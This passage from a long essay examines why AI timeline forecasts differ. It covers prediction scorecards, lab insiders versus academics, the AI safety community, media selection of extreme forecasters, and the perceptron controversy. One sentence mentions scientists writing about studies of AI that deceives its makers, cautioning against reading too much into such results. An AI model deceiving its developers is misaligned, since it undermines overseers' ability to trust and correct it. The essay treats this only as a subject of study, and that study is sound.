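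The 65% also doesn't measure the accuracy of the authors' own forecasts, because their median dates were later than the scenario's. Eli Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they had traded some plausibility for detail, since vague statements are more likely to be true. If a scenario makes 20 independent claims that each have a 90% chance of coming true, the chance that all of them come true is only 12%.

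### Why scorecards can't rank forecasters

By its September 4, 2026 issue, the AI Forecast Ledger had settled five of its 11 forecasts. It marked the predictions by Hinton, Musk and Amodei as missed, along with Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The only hit was a forecast that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which the Ledger credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about AI.

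One of the five settled forecasts proved correct, but five are too few to show how accurate AI forecasters are. Even if these were a random sample of all such predictions, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 72%. They are also far from random, because the site picks the "loudest" predictions. Each of the five came from a different person, so each person's score is either 0% or 100%.

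The one hit is doubtful too. In early 2022 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano compared their probabilities that AI would win the medal. Christiano gave 8% and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%, so Yudkowsky may well have thought it unlikely. If his figure was 16%, the result favours him over Christiano by two to one, which is mild evidence. Recording a hit for Yudkowsky without mentioning Christiano's forecast makes that evidence look much stronger than it is.

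Altman's miss shows how much the assessment of a prediction depends on its wording. He wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents "may" join the workforce that year and change what companies produce. Newport, in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, describes an OpenAI agent that spent 14 minutes failing to choose an option from a website menu. But *AI 2027* made a similar prediction, that coding agents would begin to work like employees in 2025, and its authors graded it as fairly accurate, citing the rapid growth of Anthropic's coding tool. Both judgements are reasonable, because neither prediction specified how many agents had to do how much work.

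The forecasts that can already be checked are also biased towards short timelines, because a prediction that AGI will arrive next year can be checked in a year, while LeCun's estimate that human-level AI is a decade away can't be checked yet. Taylor found that the predictions she graded for 2025 mostly overestimated AI, and suggests that people who make striking forecasts about the near future tend to be those who expect rapid progress. This would explain why famous individuals seem to have overestimated AI while most of the surveyed groups underestimated it.

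People also tend to remember whichever predictions suit their argument. Critics repeat Hinton's remark about radiologists. But in his 2022 essay, Marcus also mocked a 2015 report, published shortly after Hinton joined Google, that the company was close to developing software capable of logic, natural conversation and even flirtation. Within a year of the essay, millions of people were talking to chatbots, so the report was several years too early but right about what was coming.

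Marking predictions right or wrong also leaves out how far off they were. In 2024 Aidan McLau, an AI developer, gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. Taylor marks this as false. If either of the proofs announced in autumn 2026 is correct, McLau was less than a year too early, whereas the median ESPAI forecast was decades too late. Simon's forecast gets the same verdict, although it was off by more than 40 years.

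Comparing people who answered the same questions is fairer. In AI Digest's survey about 2025, Ajeya Cotra of METR came third, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. AI Futures Project reports that Kokotajlo came 41st out of 413 and his co-author Thomas Larsen came 16th. Kokotajlo's overall rank understates how well he did, because he answered before OpenAI announced o3, and he ranked eighth among the 138 people who answered before then. But both men expected too much progress on a test of machine-learning research, and a good rank for predicting one year's benchmarks is little evidence of whether an intelligence explosion will happen in 2027.

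Individuals can also make their own predictions easier to score. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) lists an easier and a harder task in each of five areas, and gives AI about an 80% chance of doing each easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of doing each harder one. One of the easier tasks is to play Pokémon at least as well as a typical ten-year-old, without special training. If the probabilities are right, AI should manage about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. Even this format needs many years of results, because if the true chance for each easier task were only 60% and the tasks were independent, AI would still complete at least four of the five about a third of the time.

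## Do researchers inside frontier laboratories know more, or are they biased?

Past predictions are too few to show which well-known forecasters deserve trust, so people often judge a forecast by where the forecaster works. Some assume that staff at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind know best because they see new models first. Others dismiss the same staff because they profit from excitement about AI. Both could be right, since staff can have better information than outsiders and still exaggerate what it means.

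### Twenty-five interviews

The most detailed evidence on how researchers' opinions vary with where they work comes from the 2025 interviews by Field and colleagues. They invited 182 researchers, and 25 agreed to talk anonymously for 40 to 60 minutes about whether AI would automate AI research. Participants disagreed about whether the path to such automation is already fairly clear or large obstacles remain.

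| Workplace | People | View of the path to automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier laboratories | 7 | Mostly clear |
| Formerly at frontier laboratories | 4 | Mixed |
| Universities | 9 | Spread out, with several seeing major obstacles |
| Other companies and nonprofits | 5 | Mostly major obstacles |

Field and colleagues describe a divide between the laboratories and academia, but in this table the laboratory staff differ from everyone else. The last row includes two researchers at large technology companies and a startup founder, who also have commercial reasons to be enthusiastic about AI.

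Some individuals also departed from the typical view of their group. A professor gave one of the clearest statements of the confident view. He imagined AI searching through all the choices that go into training a model, and saw no obstacle to automating the work of a doctoral student. A doctoral student doubted that language models could produce ideas that change the field, partly because nobody can recognise such an idea in advance. Fifteen participants, including both optimists and sceptics, distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. They seem to agree that coming up with good ideas is the difficult part, but disagree about how difficult it is.

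The sample is too small to prove much. Suppose six of the seven laboratory researchers and four of the nine academics saw a clear path. Even if workplace made no difference, those ten people would include at least six laboratory researchers about one time in eight by chance. The comparison also mixes workplace with seniority, because five of the nine academics were doctoral students, while all seven laboratory participants were research scientists.

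Ten of the 25 participants joined the study through recommendations or professional contacts, including contacts from MATS, which trains AI safety researchers and also funded the study. Another seven had written papers on AI-assisted research or intelligence explosions. These people have probably thought about automated AI research much more than most of their colleagues. That may help explain why 20 of the 25 called it one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

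Field alone sorted the interviews into themes, so nobody knows how often a second reader would have agreed. Anthropic's model Claude classified each transcript for the charts, including the one on the path to automation. The sample prompt in the paper includes the participant's workplace. If Claude associates laboratories with optimism, it could have classified ambiguous answers from laboratory researchers as optimistic and made the divide look wider. Hiding the participants' workplaces would have removed this risk.

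The study also can't show how far apart the groups' timelines are, because seeing major obstacles does not imply a late date.

### Why laboratory staff might expect faster progress

The participants suggested several explanations. A former laboratory scientist mainly credited first-hand experience, saying that people inside had heard arguments that progress would stop and then watched those arguments fail. Laboratory staff also said that firm believers tend to leave universities for the companies. Sceptics replied that companies answer to investors instead of reviewers, which rewards them for promising too much. Everyone interviewed at a frontier laboratory reported regular discussions there about AI improving itself, and said that managers encouraged these discussions.

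These explanations predict different things:

| Explanation | What we should see if it is the main one |
|---|---|
| Early sight of unreleased models | Staff predict the next year better than outsiders, who catch up after each release |
| Self-selection | Staff had short timelines before they joined |
| Money and careers | People give later dates in private, or after they leave |
| Daily talk with colleagues | Newcomers' dates drift towards the group's, even without new evidence |

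Seeing models early can explain only a limited gap between lab staff and outsiders. If staff saw a model six months before the public, and nothing else separated the two groups, outsiders would reach the staff's present opinions in about six months. Between the last two ESPAI surveys, the median date for HLMI moved five years closer in a little over a year. At that rate, a six-month head start would explain a gap of about two years. Even at the record pace of 2022 to 2023, it would explain only five or six years. A gap of two decades between people in the same field must have another cause as well.

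The head start may grow, however. Many of Field's participants expected companies to keep models that are good at AI research for their own use, because selling them would help competitors and use up scarce chips. One suggested that $100,000 of computing power might do research that would otherwise cost $1 million in salaries. Others thought the companies would have to sell their best models to satisfy investors. According to the paper's abstract, 17 of the 25 participants expected more models to stay internal, but in its results only half of the 20 clear answers fall in that group.

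Access also varies within companies. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that some employees have little more access to the leading models than academics do. If early access were the main reason insiders predict earlier dates, these employees should predict later dates than colleagues who work on the newest model, but nobody seems to have checked. Private information should sometimes be discouraging too, since unreleased models can disappoint and laboratory staff see failed projects that the public never does.

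A company's financial interests can distort what outsiders hear even if every researcher is honest. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff reviewed research papers and blog posts before publication, mostly for how they would look. In the same article, a former OpenAI researcher says that claims about how good AI will become were held to a much lower standard than discussion of its downsides. If ten employees wrote about next year's models, five hopefully and five doubtfully, and reviewers passed all the hopeful articles but only two of the doubtful ones, the public would see five hopeful articles and two doubtful ones from an evenly split company. However, the downsides the researcher mentioned need not include slow progress, and Transformer gives no figures for how often reviewers block anything.

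### Why academics might expect slower progress

Academics also face pressures that can bias them. Some told Field that their profession rewards criticism, and one professor said that colleagues take a lack of it as a sign of ignorance. Another participant, a doctoral student, said that anyone who raises an intelligence explosion at a university risks looking like a crackpot. A laboratory scientist thought academics also feared for their funding, although that is an outsider's view. Professors whose research competes with language models also have a career interest in seeing those models fail.

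Fear of ridicule can't be the whole explanation, because Field's academics remained more sceptical when they spoke anonymously. But the fear may also discourage people from thinking about the subject at all. One student doubted that most AI researchers had considered it.

Remembering failed promises gives academics some good reason to doubt. But if this were the main cause of their scepticism, researchers with the longest careers should predict the latest dates, and surveys have found no significant link between career length and predicted dates.

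Academics also have much less computing power. According to Transformer, training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing. University researchers can test a model once it is public, but they can't watch successively larger models improve before release, so they may notice progress late. But they have less reason to mistake their own employer's latest success for a general trend.

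Job changes alone could create a gap between the forecasts of academics and laboratory researchers, even if nobody learned anything or changed their mind. For example, if 50 out of 100 academics expect AGI by 2030 and 20 of those 50 take jobs at laboratories, only 30 of the 80 remaining academics (about 38%) expect it by then, compared with all 20 of the new laboratory employees.

### People who left, and people who never joined

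Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and his timeline is still fairly short. A wish to please his employer can't explain it now. But his case is only a weak test of the financial explanation, because a famous scientist in his seventies had little to lose by leaving. It also doesn't separate the effect of seeing results early from the effect of talking with colleagues every day, because the company insiders who influenced his forecast may have passed on real information, their own fears, or both.

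Daniel Kokotajlo took a larger financial risk. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to promise not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose his shares as a result. OpenAI later let him keep them. His median date for AGI moved by only about a year around that time, so giving up his salary did not change his forecast much. Self-selection explains his views much better, because he published his scenario of rapid progress, "What 2026 Looks Like", before he joined the company. But he still has a career interest in AI timelines, because his forecasting group owes its fame to *AI 2027*.

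In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned before his equity had vested and warned that AI could kill all humans, NDTV reported. His warning is also hard to explain by money. But public resignations are a biased sample of departures, because employees who quit in alarm make the news more often than those who quit because the work seems less important than they had hoped. His warning also doesn't show when he expects AI to become capable of killing everyone.

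Yoshua Bengio has a short or middling timeline but does not work at a frontier laboratory. None of the four explanations for laboratory staff's timelines applies to him in its simple form, so a researcher can take an early date seriously on public evidence alone. However, his 2023 forecast extended as late as 2043, so where people work could well explain why many laboratory staff expect transformative AI much sooner.

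Yann LeCun worked at Meta for more than a decade, with a large salary and colleagues who were building language models, yet he still thought such models would never reach humanlike intelligence. Working at a frontier company therefore doesn't make everyone expect transformative AI soon. However, he ran a basic research group, so his daily conversations may have differed from those in a team that trains commercial models.

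Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said that AI agents advanced more slowly than he expected. Meta spends enormous sums on AI, so his remark shows that executives do not always talk up technology they have invested in. Private information can also lead insiders to expect transformative AI later. But the remark may not have been against his interests, because the head of a company whose models trail its rivals' might prefer to blame the pace of the whole field.

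Calls for a slower pace, such as the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" and Dario Amodei's later essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, count against the idea that laboratories only want to sell as much AI as possible. But a company in the lead can gain from rules that hold back its competitors. Transformer also accuses AI companies of "safety-washing", which it defines as warning that powerful AI could be catastrophic and then presenting themselves as the people who must build it first. Such a warning also advertises the product. Signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up shares, and a colleague's example may be enough to persuade someone to sign.

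Given these cases, money is a poor explanation for what individual researchers believe, though it may still affect what their companies publish. Seeing results early probably does help researchers predict the next few months. Self-selection and daily conversation with colleagues look like more plausible explanations for the larger differences in timelines, but the evidence for them is mostly anecdotal. A laboratory could test them at little cost by asking new employees when they expect transformative AI, on their first day and again a year later, and comparing the change with that among researchers who had turned down its offers.

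### Do the people who build AI see more of its faults?

*The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) argues that trust in a technology does not simply increase with closeness to it. In the sociologist's earlier study of missile guidance, the engineers who produced the figures for a missile's accuracy knew how many assumptions lay behind them, while the officials who relied on the missile had fewer doubts. Outsiders who distrusted the whole programme, or preferred a different weapon, had the most doubts. On a graph of doubt against distance from the technology, the loyal users sit in a dip, the trough of the title, between the engineers and the outsiders.

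Field's interviews fit only half of this pattern. The academics, especially those who favour other methods, resemble MacKenzie's doubtful outsiders. But the laboratory scientists, who are supposed to know the weak points, were the most confident group.

Researchers inside frontier laboratories may really belong in MacKenzie's certainty trough, among the people who use a technology more than they build it and doubt it least. Few of them build every part of an automated researcher, and most use their company's models every day to write code. The doubtful insiders would then be the smaller number of people who record how often the models fail. Testing this would require comparing such people with managers and sales staff at the same company, but Field's laboratory participants were all research scientists. MacKenzie also studied missiles that already existed, whereas forecasting transformative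 AI requires judging how soon someone will fix the faults of today's models, which is different from knowing what those faults are.

The people who build a system may not be the best judges of it. Lahsen (2005), in *Seductive Simulations?*, tested MacKenzie's idea on climate models by interviewing the scientists who made them and observing them over a long period. She found that makers and users were hard to separate, and that modellers were sometimes worse than users at seeing where their models fell short. Laboratory staff could likewise understand how a language model works better than anyone else and still miss faults that are obvious to a lawyer using it.

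Company experts also tend to be more confident than other experts about energy technology. *Quantifying the Effects of Expert Selection and Elicitation Design on Experts' Confidence* (Nemet, Diaz Anadon and Verdolini, 2016) combined 16 studies in which 169 experts forecast the cost of five energy technologies in 2030. Experts from private companies generally gave narrower ranges of likely costs than academics and public-sector experts, though the size and direction of the difference varied by technology. A narrower range indicates more confidence, but not necessarily more optimism. The finding makes it less likely that the gap in AI is entirely due to unreleased models or the culture of Silicon Valley, but it doesn't show whether the company experts' confidence was justified.

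### A community around AI safety

Many people with short timelines belong to a network of nonprofits, funders and online forums concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and work outside both frontier laboratories and conventional university departments. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes this network as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Its ideas come largely from effective altruism, the study of existential risks and longtermism, the view that the long-run future matters enormously. The paper identifies four activities that hold the community together: online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions.

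Forecasting is on that list because a timeline can change what people do. Someone who is convinced that AGI is three years away has a strong reason to change careers now, and may then join a group that produces more forecasts. The podcast *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed* presents this as a way the community keeps renewing its own sense of urgency.

Short timelines can also weaken outside criticism. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that people who expect AGI within two years may not want to spend time writing papers. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to review one. If researchers publish on their own forums, most of the people who check their arguments already share their assumptions. Transformer also quotes scientists who see a warning in the ape-language research of 50 years ago, when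 a close-knit field read too much into what its animals did. They were writing about studies of AI that deceives its makers, but forecasters could make the same mistake.

This account shows how a belief could spread without good evidence, but the belief could still be right, because a community that was right about an approaching danger would also recruit people and feel urgent. Ahmed and colleagues studied only this community in depth, so their work can't establish that it is more closed than other groups, such as the critics of language models. Its members also have different financial interests from laboratory staff. Many of them would like AI to advance more slowly, although their salaries often depend on donors who consider AI an emergency.

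The safety community's close ties to the laboratories spread information as well as opinion. Transformer reports that safety researchers around San Francisco typically have close friends or partners in the laboratories, so they may hear about unreleased models from them. But METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier laboratories, so however careful METR's work was, its agreement with Anthropic that AI is speeding up research is less independent than agreement from people without such ties would be.

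The critics have ties to the safety community too. Transformer gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on transformative AI. David Krueger, whom Transformer quotes on academia's suspicion of the safety community, is one of Field's co-authors. Much of what outsiders know about the community's habits therefore comes from people who know it well but share some of its assumptions.

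### China and Europe

If local culture shapes timelines, researchers far from San Francisco should give different ones. A professor from China told Field that people on the Chinese social network Weibo think an intelligence explosion is impossible or many years away. He said Chinese AI companies are mainly interested in useful products and profits. Participants with experience of Europe, particularly Germany and Britain, also reported more scepticism there than in Silicon Valley. This evidence consists of a few people's impressions of what others think, and Field and colleagues call it speculative.

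The ESPAI surveys, however, found that respondents educated in Asia expected HLMI sooner than those educated in North America. Both findings could be true, because Asia is much larger than China and someone can expect HLMI fairly soon without believing that AI will then improve itself explosively. But the surveys make it hard to attribute short timelines simply to Californian culture.

Britain does not fit this pattern well either. London has Google DeepMind's headquarters and one of the largest concentrations of AI safety researchers outside the San Francisco area. European experts were also generally more confident than American experts in the energy forecasts that Nemet and colleagues analysed, so they aren't cautious about every technology. The scepticism that Field's participants noticed may vary more by university and circle of friends than by country.

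## Why do prominent figures hold views far from the middle?

Workplace and local culture may shift a whole group's forecasts, but the people journalists quote most often also disagree with their own colleagues. The 2023 ESPAI survey provides a definition of the middle that treats early and late dates alike. A median date is far from the middle if it falls among the earliest 15% of answers about HLMI (2030 or before) or the latest 15% (2073 or after).

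Kokotajlo and Hassabis are far from the middle by this standard, though probably less so than in 2023, since the field's forecasts have also moved earlier. Famous sceptics are harder to find at the other end. In their best-known statements, LeCun and Marcus don't put AGI as late as 2073, and Erdil's 2040 is close to the middle. The sceptics stand out more for their certainty than for their dates. Most respondents to the AAAI survey thought scaling was unlikely to produce AGI, whereas LeCun rules out LLMs altogether.

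### How one spread of opinion can look like two camps

Suppose, as an invented illustration, that 1,000 researchers each have a median date for AGI. The typical wait is 20 years, and the logarithms of the waits follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.8. About two thirds of the researchers then expect AGI in nine to 45 years, a slightly narrower spread than in the real survey. If they lined up from the earliest date to the latest, their waits would typically look like this:

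| Place in the line | Years until AGI |
|---|---|
| Earliest | 1.5 |
| 10th | 3 |
| 250th | 12 |
| 500th | 20 |
| 750th | 34 |
| 991st | 130 |
| Latest | 270 |

The shortest and longest forecasts in this example are far apart mainly because there are so many researchers to choose from. With only ten researchers, they would typically be about 6 and 70 years. Nobody in the example has a financial motive or an unusual personality.

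Now suppose that journalists quote 40% of the researchers who expect AGI either within five years or more than 80 years from now, but only 2% of the rest. The two extreme groups contain about 84 people, so journalists quote about 34 of them and 18 of the other 916. Nearly two thirds of the researchers quoted then come from 8% of the field. A reader would see two opposing camps with a few people between them, although most researchers are near the centre and the forecasts range from early to late without a gap.

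Extreme answers are also more likely than ordinary ones to be partly accidental. The wording of a question alone moved the ESPAI date for HLMI by 17 years. Suppose that accidents of this kind cause half of the variation in the logarithms, and lasting differences of opinion cause the other half. If someone asked the researcher who said 1.5 years again, the best guess at the new answer would be halfway back to the middle on a logarithmic scale:

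√(1.5 × 20) ≈ 5.5 years

The researcher who said 270 years would move to about 73 years. This correction should be much smaller for famous forecasters, because they have usually had years to think. Kokotajlo has defended his dates in public too often for them to be a hasty answer.

Selection explains some people's prominence better than others'. Kokotajlo became famous for his forecasts, so most people would probably never have heard of him if he had expected AGI in 2045. Hinton and LeCun were famous scientists before many people asked them when AGI would arrive. Journalists can still quote only their most striking remarks, but selection can't explain why the two men disagree.

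### Are better-known experts less accurate?

In his study of political experts, Tetlock also examined whether the news media favour people who forecast well. In *The Problem with Punditry*, he describes two groups who made ten-year forecasts between 1985 and 2005. "Boomsters" gave an average chance of 65% to hopeful outcomes, such as a tranquil Middle East, that happened only 15% of the time. "Doomsters" gave 70% to bleak ones, such as the break-up of Canada, that happened 12% of the time. Always answering 65% for the hopeful outcomes and 70% for the bleak ones would give Brier scores of about 0.38 and 0.44, both much worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%.

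Tetlock thinks the media reward confident experts with a simple story because they hold an audience. He asks readers to imagine a television executive choosing between two guests. One weighs several arguments and concludes that things will probably stay much as they are, while the other warns that radicals are about to seize a country and send oil prices soaring. In *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* (Knowledge at Wharton), he says that an expert who wants a lot of media attention shouldn't be diffident.

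*Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) lists a moderate correlation of 0.33 between fame and overconfidence in Tetlock's data, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If both traits follow bell curves, about 61% of the better-known half of experts would also be in the more overconfident half, compared with 50% if fame made no difference. This is a reason to be somewhat cautious about famous forecasters, but many well-known experts would still be less overconfident than obscure ones.

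The figure also has limits. The study measured fame by how often someone advised on policy, worked as a consultant or appeared in the media, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of television. Overconfidence is also only one kind of inaccuracy, and we can't tell from the correlation whether confident people attract attention or attention makes people confident. Tetlock's better-known result about foxes and hedgehogs looks weaker in later data too. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that the link between thinking style and accuracy had a size of 0.35 in his original study but only 0.09 in a later tournament.

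Scientific reputation, unlike media fame, doesn't seem to go with worse forecasting. Atanasov and Himmelstein cite two studies that compared forecasting accuracy with the h-index, a measure of how much a scientist has published and how often others cite it. One found no correlation, and the other found a slight tendency for scientists with a higher index to forecast better. So the scientific standing of Hinton and LeCun is no reason to expect bad forecasts from them. Their popularity with interviewers might be, though nobody has tested this for AI.

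Bold forecasters also benefit from the way people remember predictions. In WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, Tetlock says that hedgehogs made a disproportionate share of the most far-sighted predictions of the past 50 years but had worse "batting averages" than foxes. Suppose one of ten surprising events happens, after a hedgehog gave each a 90% chance and a fox gave each a 10% chance. The hedgehog will be famous for foreseeing it, but her average Brier score is 0.73 and the fox's is 0.09 (lower is better).

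### Forecasts that attract money and attention

A prominent person's forecast can change what other people do. The sociology of expectations treats promises and warnings as acts as well as descriptions of the future, because they attract money, staff and political attention (Borup, Brown and colleagues' 2006 editorial, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*). Harro van Lente's *Navigating foresight in a sea of expectations* describes the field as the study of how people produce and circulate expectations informally, outside official planning exercises. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, argue that expectations matter most before a technology has proved its practical value, when its backers still need to keep investment coming.

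An AI company founder who needs money for chips years before the resulting models earn revenue has to persuade investors that very capable AI will come soon enough to repay them. He may sincerely believe this, since people who don't are less likely to found such companies. But his forecast also helps him raise money for the work that would make it true, an advantage he has over forecasters who aren't building AI.

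AI researchers have made exaggerated promises since the field began. Herbert Simon announced that "over Christmas, Allen Newell and I invented a thinking machine", and *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) says such claims became a habit in the field. American military funders came to expect machines that translated Russian and robots that slipped behind enemy lines. When they found that the programs worked only in simplified artificial worlds, they withdrew money from projects across the field. A researcher who exaggerates may therefore get most of the benefit, while colleagues share the loss of funding when the promise fails.

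Warnings of catastrophe can have similar effects, because a near date helps win donations, recruits and meetings with ministers. But a successful warning can make its forecast look wrong. If Kokotajlo persuaded governments to slow AI down, superintelligence would arrive later than he had predicted, and critics might say he was wrong. His group now avoids this problem by giving dates that assume no slowdown.

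Professional critics also have a stake in what people expect of AI. Newspapers want a sceptic when other people are making large claims, and a critic known for doubting LLMs would lose part of his audience if he announced that LLMs were about to reach AGI. His doubts may also steer money and attention towards other methods. Critics can be sincere despite these incentives, but working outside a frontier laboratory doesn't by itself make their forecasts disinterested.

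### The neural-network controversy

Hinton and LeCun built their careers on neural networks, a method that most of their colleagues once rejected. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built an early neural network, the Perceptron, which learned to recognise images by adjusting the strength of its connections. The US Navy paid for much of the work, and in 1958 newspapers announced that intelligent machines were coming soon.

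A rival group thought that intelligence required explicit rules for manipulating symbols, as in logic or chess. Cardon and colleagues report that this group, at three American universities, received 75% of the AI funding from the Air Force and the defence research agency ARPA between 1964 and 1974. In 1969 two of its leaders, Marvin Minsky and the mathematician Seymour Papert, published a book on what simple perceptrons could not do.

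Their best-known example is "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. In a network with one layer of adjustable connections, the output switches on if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than a threshold t. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, and the weights w₁ and w₂ measure how strongly each input counts. To compute XOR, the network has to meet four conditions:

- With both inputs off, the output stays off, so t is at least 0.
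- With only the first input on, the output switches on, so w₁ > t.
- With only the second input on, the output switches on, so w₂ > t.
- With both inputs on, the output stays off, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ t.

The second and third conditions together require w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t isn't negative, 2t is at least as large as t. This contradicts the fourth condition, so no choice of weights can work.

The proof is correct, but adding another layer removes the difficulty. One artificial neuron can detect that at least one input is on, another can detect that both are on, and a third can switch on only when the first neuron is on and the second is off. The real problem was training networks with several layers, and the proof did not show that this was impossible.

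Many researchers took the proofs in *Perceptrons* to mean that neural networks had no future. Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argues that this became the official interpretation because the rule-based approach was establishing itself as the legitimate form of AI, with its own authorities and control over funding. The proofs could be read differently, and when neural networks revived in the late 1980s, researchers reinterpreted them and rewrote the history of the dispute.

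The revival followed a 1986 paper, co-written by Hinton, that showed how to train networks with several layers by working backwards from the errors in their output and adjusting each connection to reduce them. LeCun soon used networks to read handwritten postcodes. But from about 1995 to 2007, neural networks fell out of favour again. Conferences rejected papers on them, and a computer-vision researcher told Cardon and colleagues that when LeCun visited the lab where the researcher worked, nobody wanted to have lunch with him. Critics preferred methods that were mathematically guaranteed to find the best solution, a guarantee neural networks lacked. LeCun replied that if networks worked better in practice, the theory was unsuitable.

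By the same researcher's account, a network from Hinton's group won an image-recognition contest in 2012 with an error rate about ten percentage points below its nearest rivals'. Much larger image collections and faster chips had made this possible. The sceptics of the 1990s had been partly right, because few laboratories could get large networks to work at the time, but they wrongly assumed that this would remain true.

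Hinton and LeCun could reasonably draw opposite lessons from this history. Hinton could conclude that arguments about what neural networks will never do tend to fail once the networks get bigger. To him, LeCun's claim that LLMs can't reach humanlike intelligence might sound like Minsky and Papert's view of perceptrons. LeCun could conclude that a field can put nearly all its money and prestige behind the wrong method, and that a small group should keep working on an unpopular alternative. To him, LLMs might resemble the rule-based programs of the 1960s.

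Both men also learned that they could be right when most of their colleagues disagreed. That counts in their favour, but a contrarian who has been right once can still be more likely to be wrong the next time. Suppose that one contrarian scientist in ten has exceptional judgement and is right half the time, while the others are right 5% of the time. A contrarian chosen at random then has a 9.5% chance of being right. One who has already been right once has a 53% chance of belonging to the exceptional group, and about a 29% chance of being right again, which is about three times the chance for a contrarian chosen at random.

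People also remember the contrarians who turned out to be right. In The Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?*, Papert says the standard account gives him a part in a romantic story, and that its fairy-tale quality adds to the excitement about neural networks. Such stories leave out researchers who spent just as long on methods that never worked. The success of neural networks also doesn't show that Hinton or LeCun is good at predicting when advances will happen, because 26 years passed between the 1986 paper and the 2012 contest.

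### What the critics hope to build

The best-known critics of LLMs mostly have a competing approach:

| Critic | What he thinks AI needs | His stake in it |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | World models | A company that develops them |
| Sutton | Learning from experience | A research career in reinforcement learning |
| Chollet | Program synthesis, in which AI writes small programs to solve new problems | A company that works on it |
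| Marcus | Neural networks combined with explicit symbols and rules | Decades of argument for such hybrids |

If LLMs reach AGI without these additions, each man's approach will seem less necessary, and investors and students will have less reason to choose it. The four approaches also differ, so at least some of the critics must be wrong about what is missing, unless AGI needs several of them.

These stakes give the critics a reason to say that LLMs will fail, but not that AGI is far away. Someone raising money for an alternative to LLMs needs investors to believe that it will work within their lifetimes. This may help explain why so few famous sceptics give very late dates. In 2025 Chollet suggested that AGI might be about five years away, and Sutton has given a 25% chance that researchers will understand intelligence by 2030. LeCun has been more careful. He once said that his plans might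 take five to ten years if everything went well, but that they would almost certainly run into problems.

People can also acquire a stake in a view because they already believe it. In January 2022, while working for a company that was building language models, LeCun was already saying that text alone could not teach a model how objects move. He started his own company later, so the wish to promote it can't have caused his opinion, though it could make the opinion harder to give up.

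### Two changes of mind in 2023

Hinton and Bengio both changed their minds publicly in the months after ChatGPT appeared, which suggests that a scientist's interests don't determine his opinions. Hinton said he had expected AI smarter than people to be 30 to 50 years away or more, and that he no longer thought so. Bengio had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but then gave a range of five to 20 years.

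Hinton gave reasons that others could examine. He had spent much of his career trying to make computers learn more like brains, but had come to suspect that digital networks might already have a better way to learn. Many copies of one model can train on different data and then combine what they learned by sharing their connection strengths, which people can't do.

Both men also had something to lose by warning that their life's work might end in disaster, and Bengio moved much of his research to AI safety. Pride can't explain why they moved to earlier dates. An early date does flatter the inventors of deep learning, since it implies that their invention will soon surpass the human mind, but they had the same motive in 2020, when they gave later dates.

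The evidence has weaknesses. Hinton and Bengio are old colleagues, so their changes of mind were not independent. They moved in the same direction as the ESPAI respondents that year, and their warnings brought them much more public attention. Large revisions also aren't generally a sign of good forecasting. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that tournament forecasters who revised their probabilities in small steps tended to be more accurate than those who made big jumps, with a correlation of 0.45 between the size of revisions and the size of errors on other questions. Those questions were mostly about events within a year, though, and a real surprise can justify a big jump.

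### When does the origin of a belief matter?

None of these explanations shows who is right. A founder may predict AGI by 2031 because he needs investors, and AGI may still arrive by then. Rejecting a belief merely because of where it came from is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy.

Where a view comes from matters when an outsider relies on someone's word, because it affects how likely that person would be to say the same thing if it were false. Suppose the outsider gives AGI by 2031 a 25% chance. She thinks a founder who stands to gain from predicting it has a 90% chance of doing so if it is coming and an 80% chance if it isn't. His prediction has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or about 1.1, and raises her estimate only to 27%. A researcher with nothing to gain might have a 40% chance of making the same prediction if AGI were coming and a 10% chance if it weren't. That ratio is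 4, which raises her estimate to 57%.

The founder's motive makes his prediction weak evidence for early AGI, but not evidence against it. When the outsider learns that he needs investors, she should move her estimate back towards her original 25%, but not below it. If he unexpectedly said that AGI would not arrive by 2031, she should give his statement more weight. On the same assumptions, he would say this with a probability of 10% if AGI were coming by then and 20% if it weren't, so her estimate would fall from 25% to 14%.

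Where an argument comes from matters much less when other people can check it. Anyone can confirm Minsky and Papert's result about XOR without knowing who paid for their research. But they also suspected that networks with more layers would be no more useful, and they presented this as an intuitive judgement. Readers who accepted that judgement were trusting two leaders of the rival approach.

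## How should a non-expert weigh experts who disagree?

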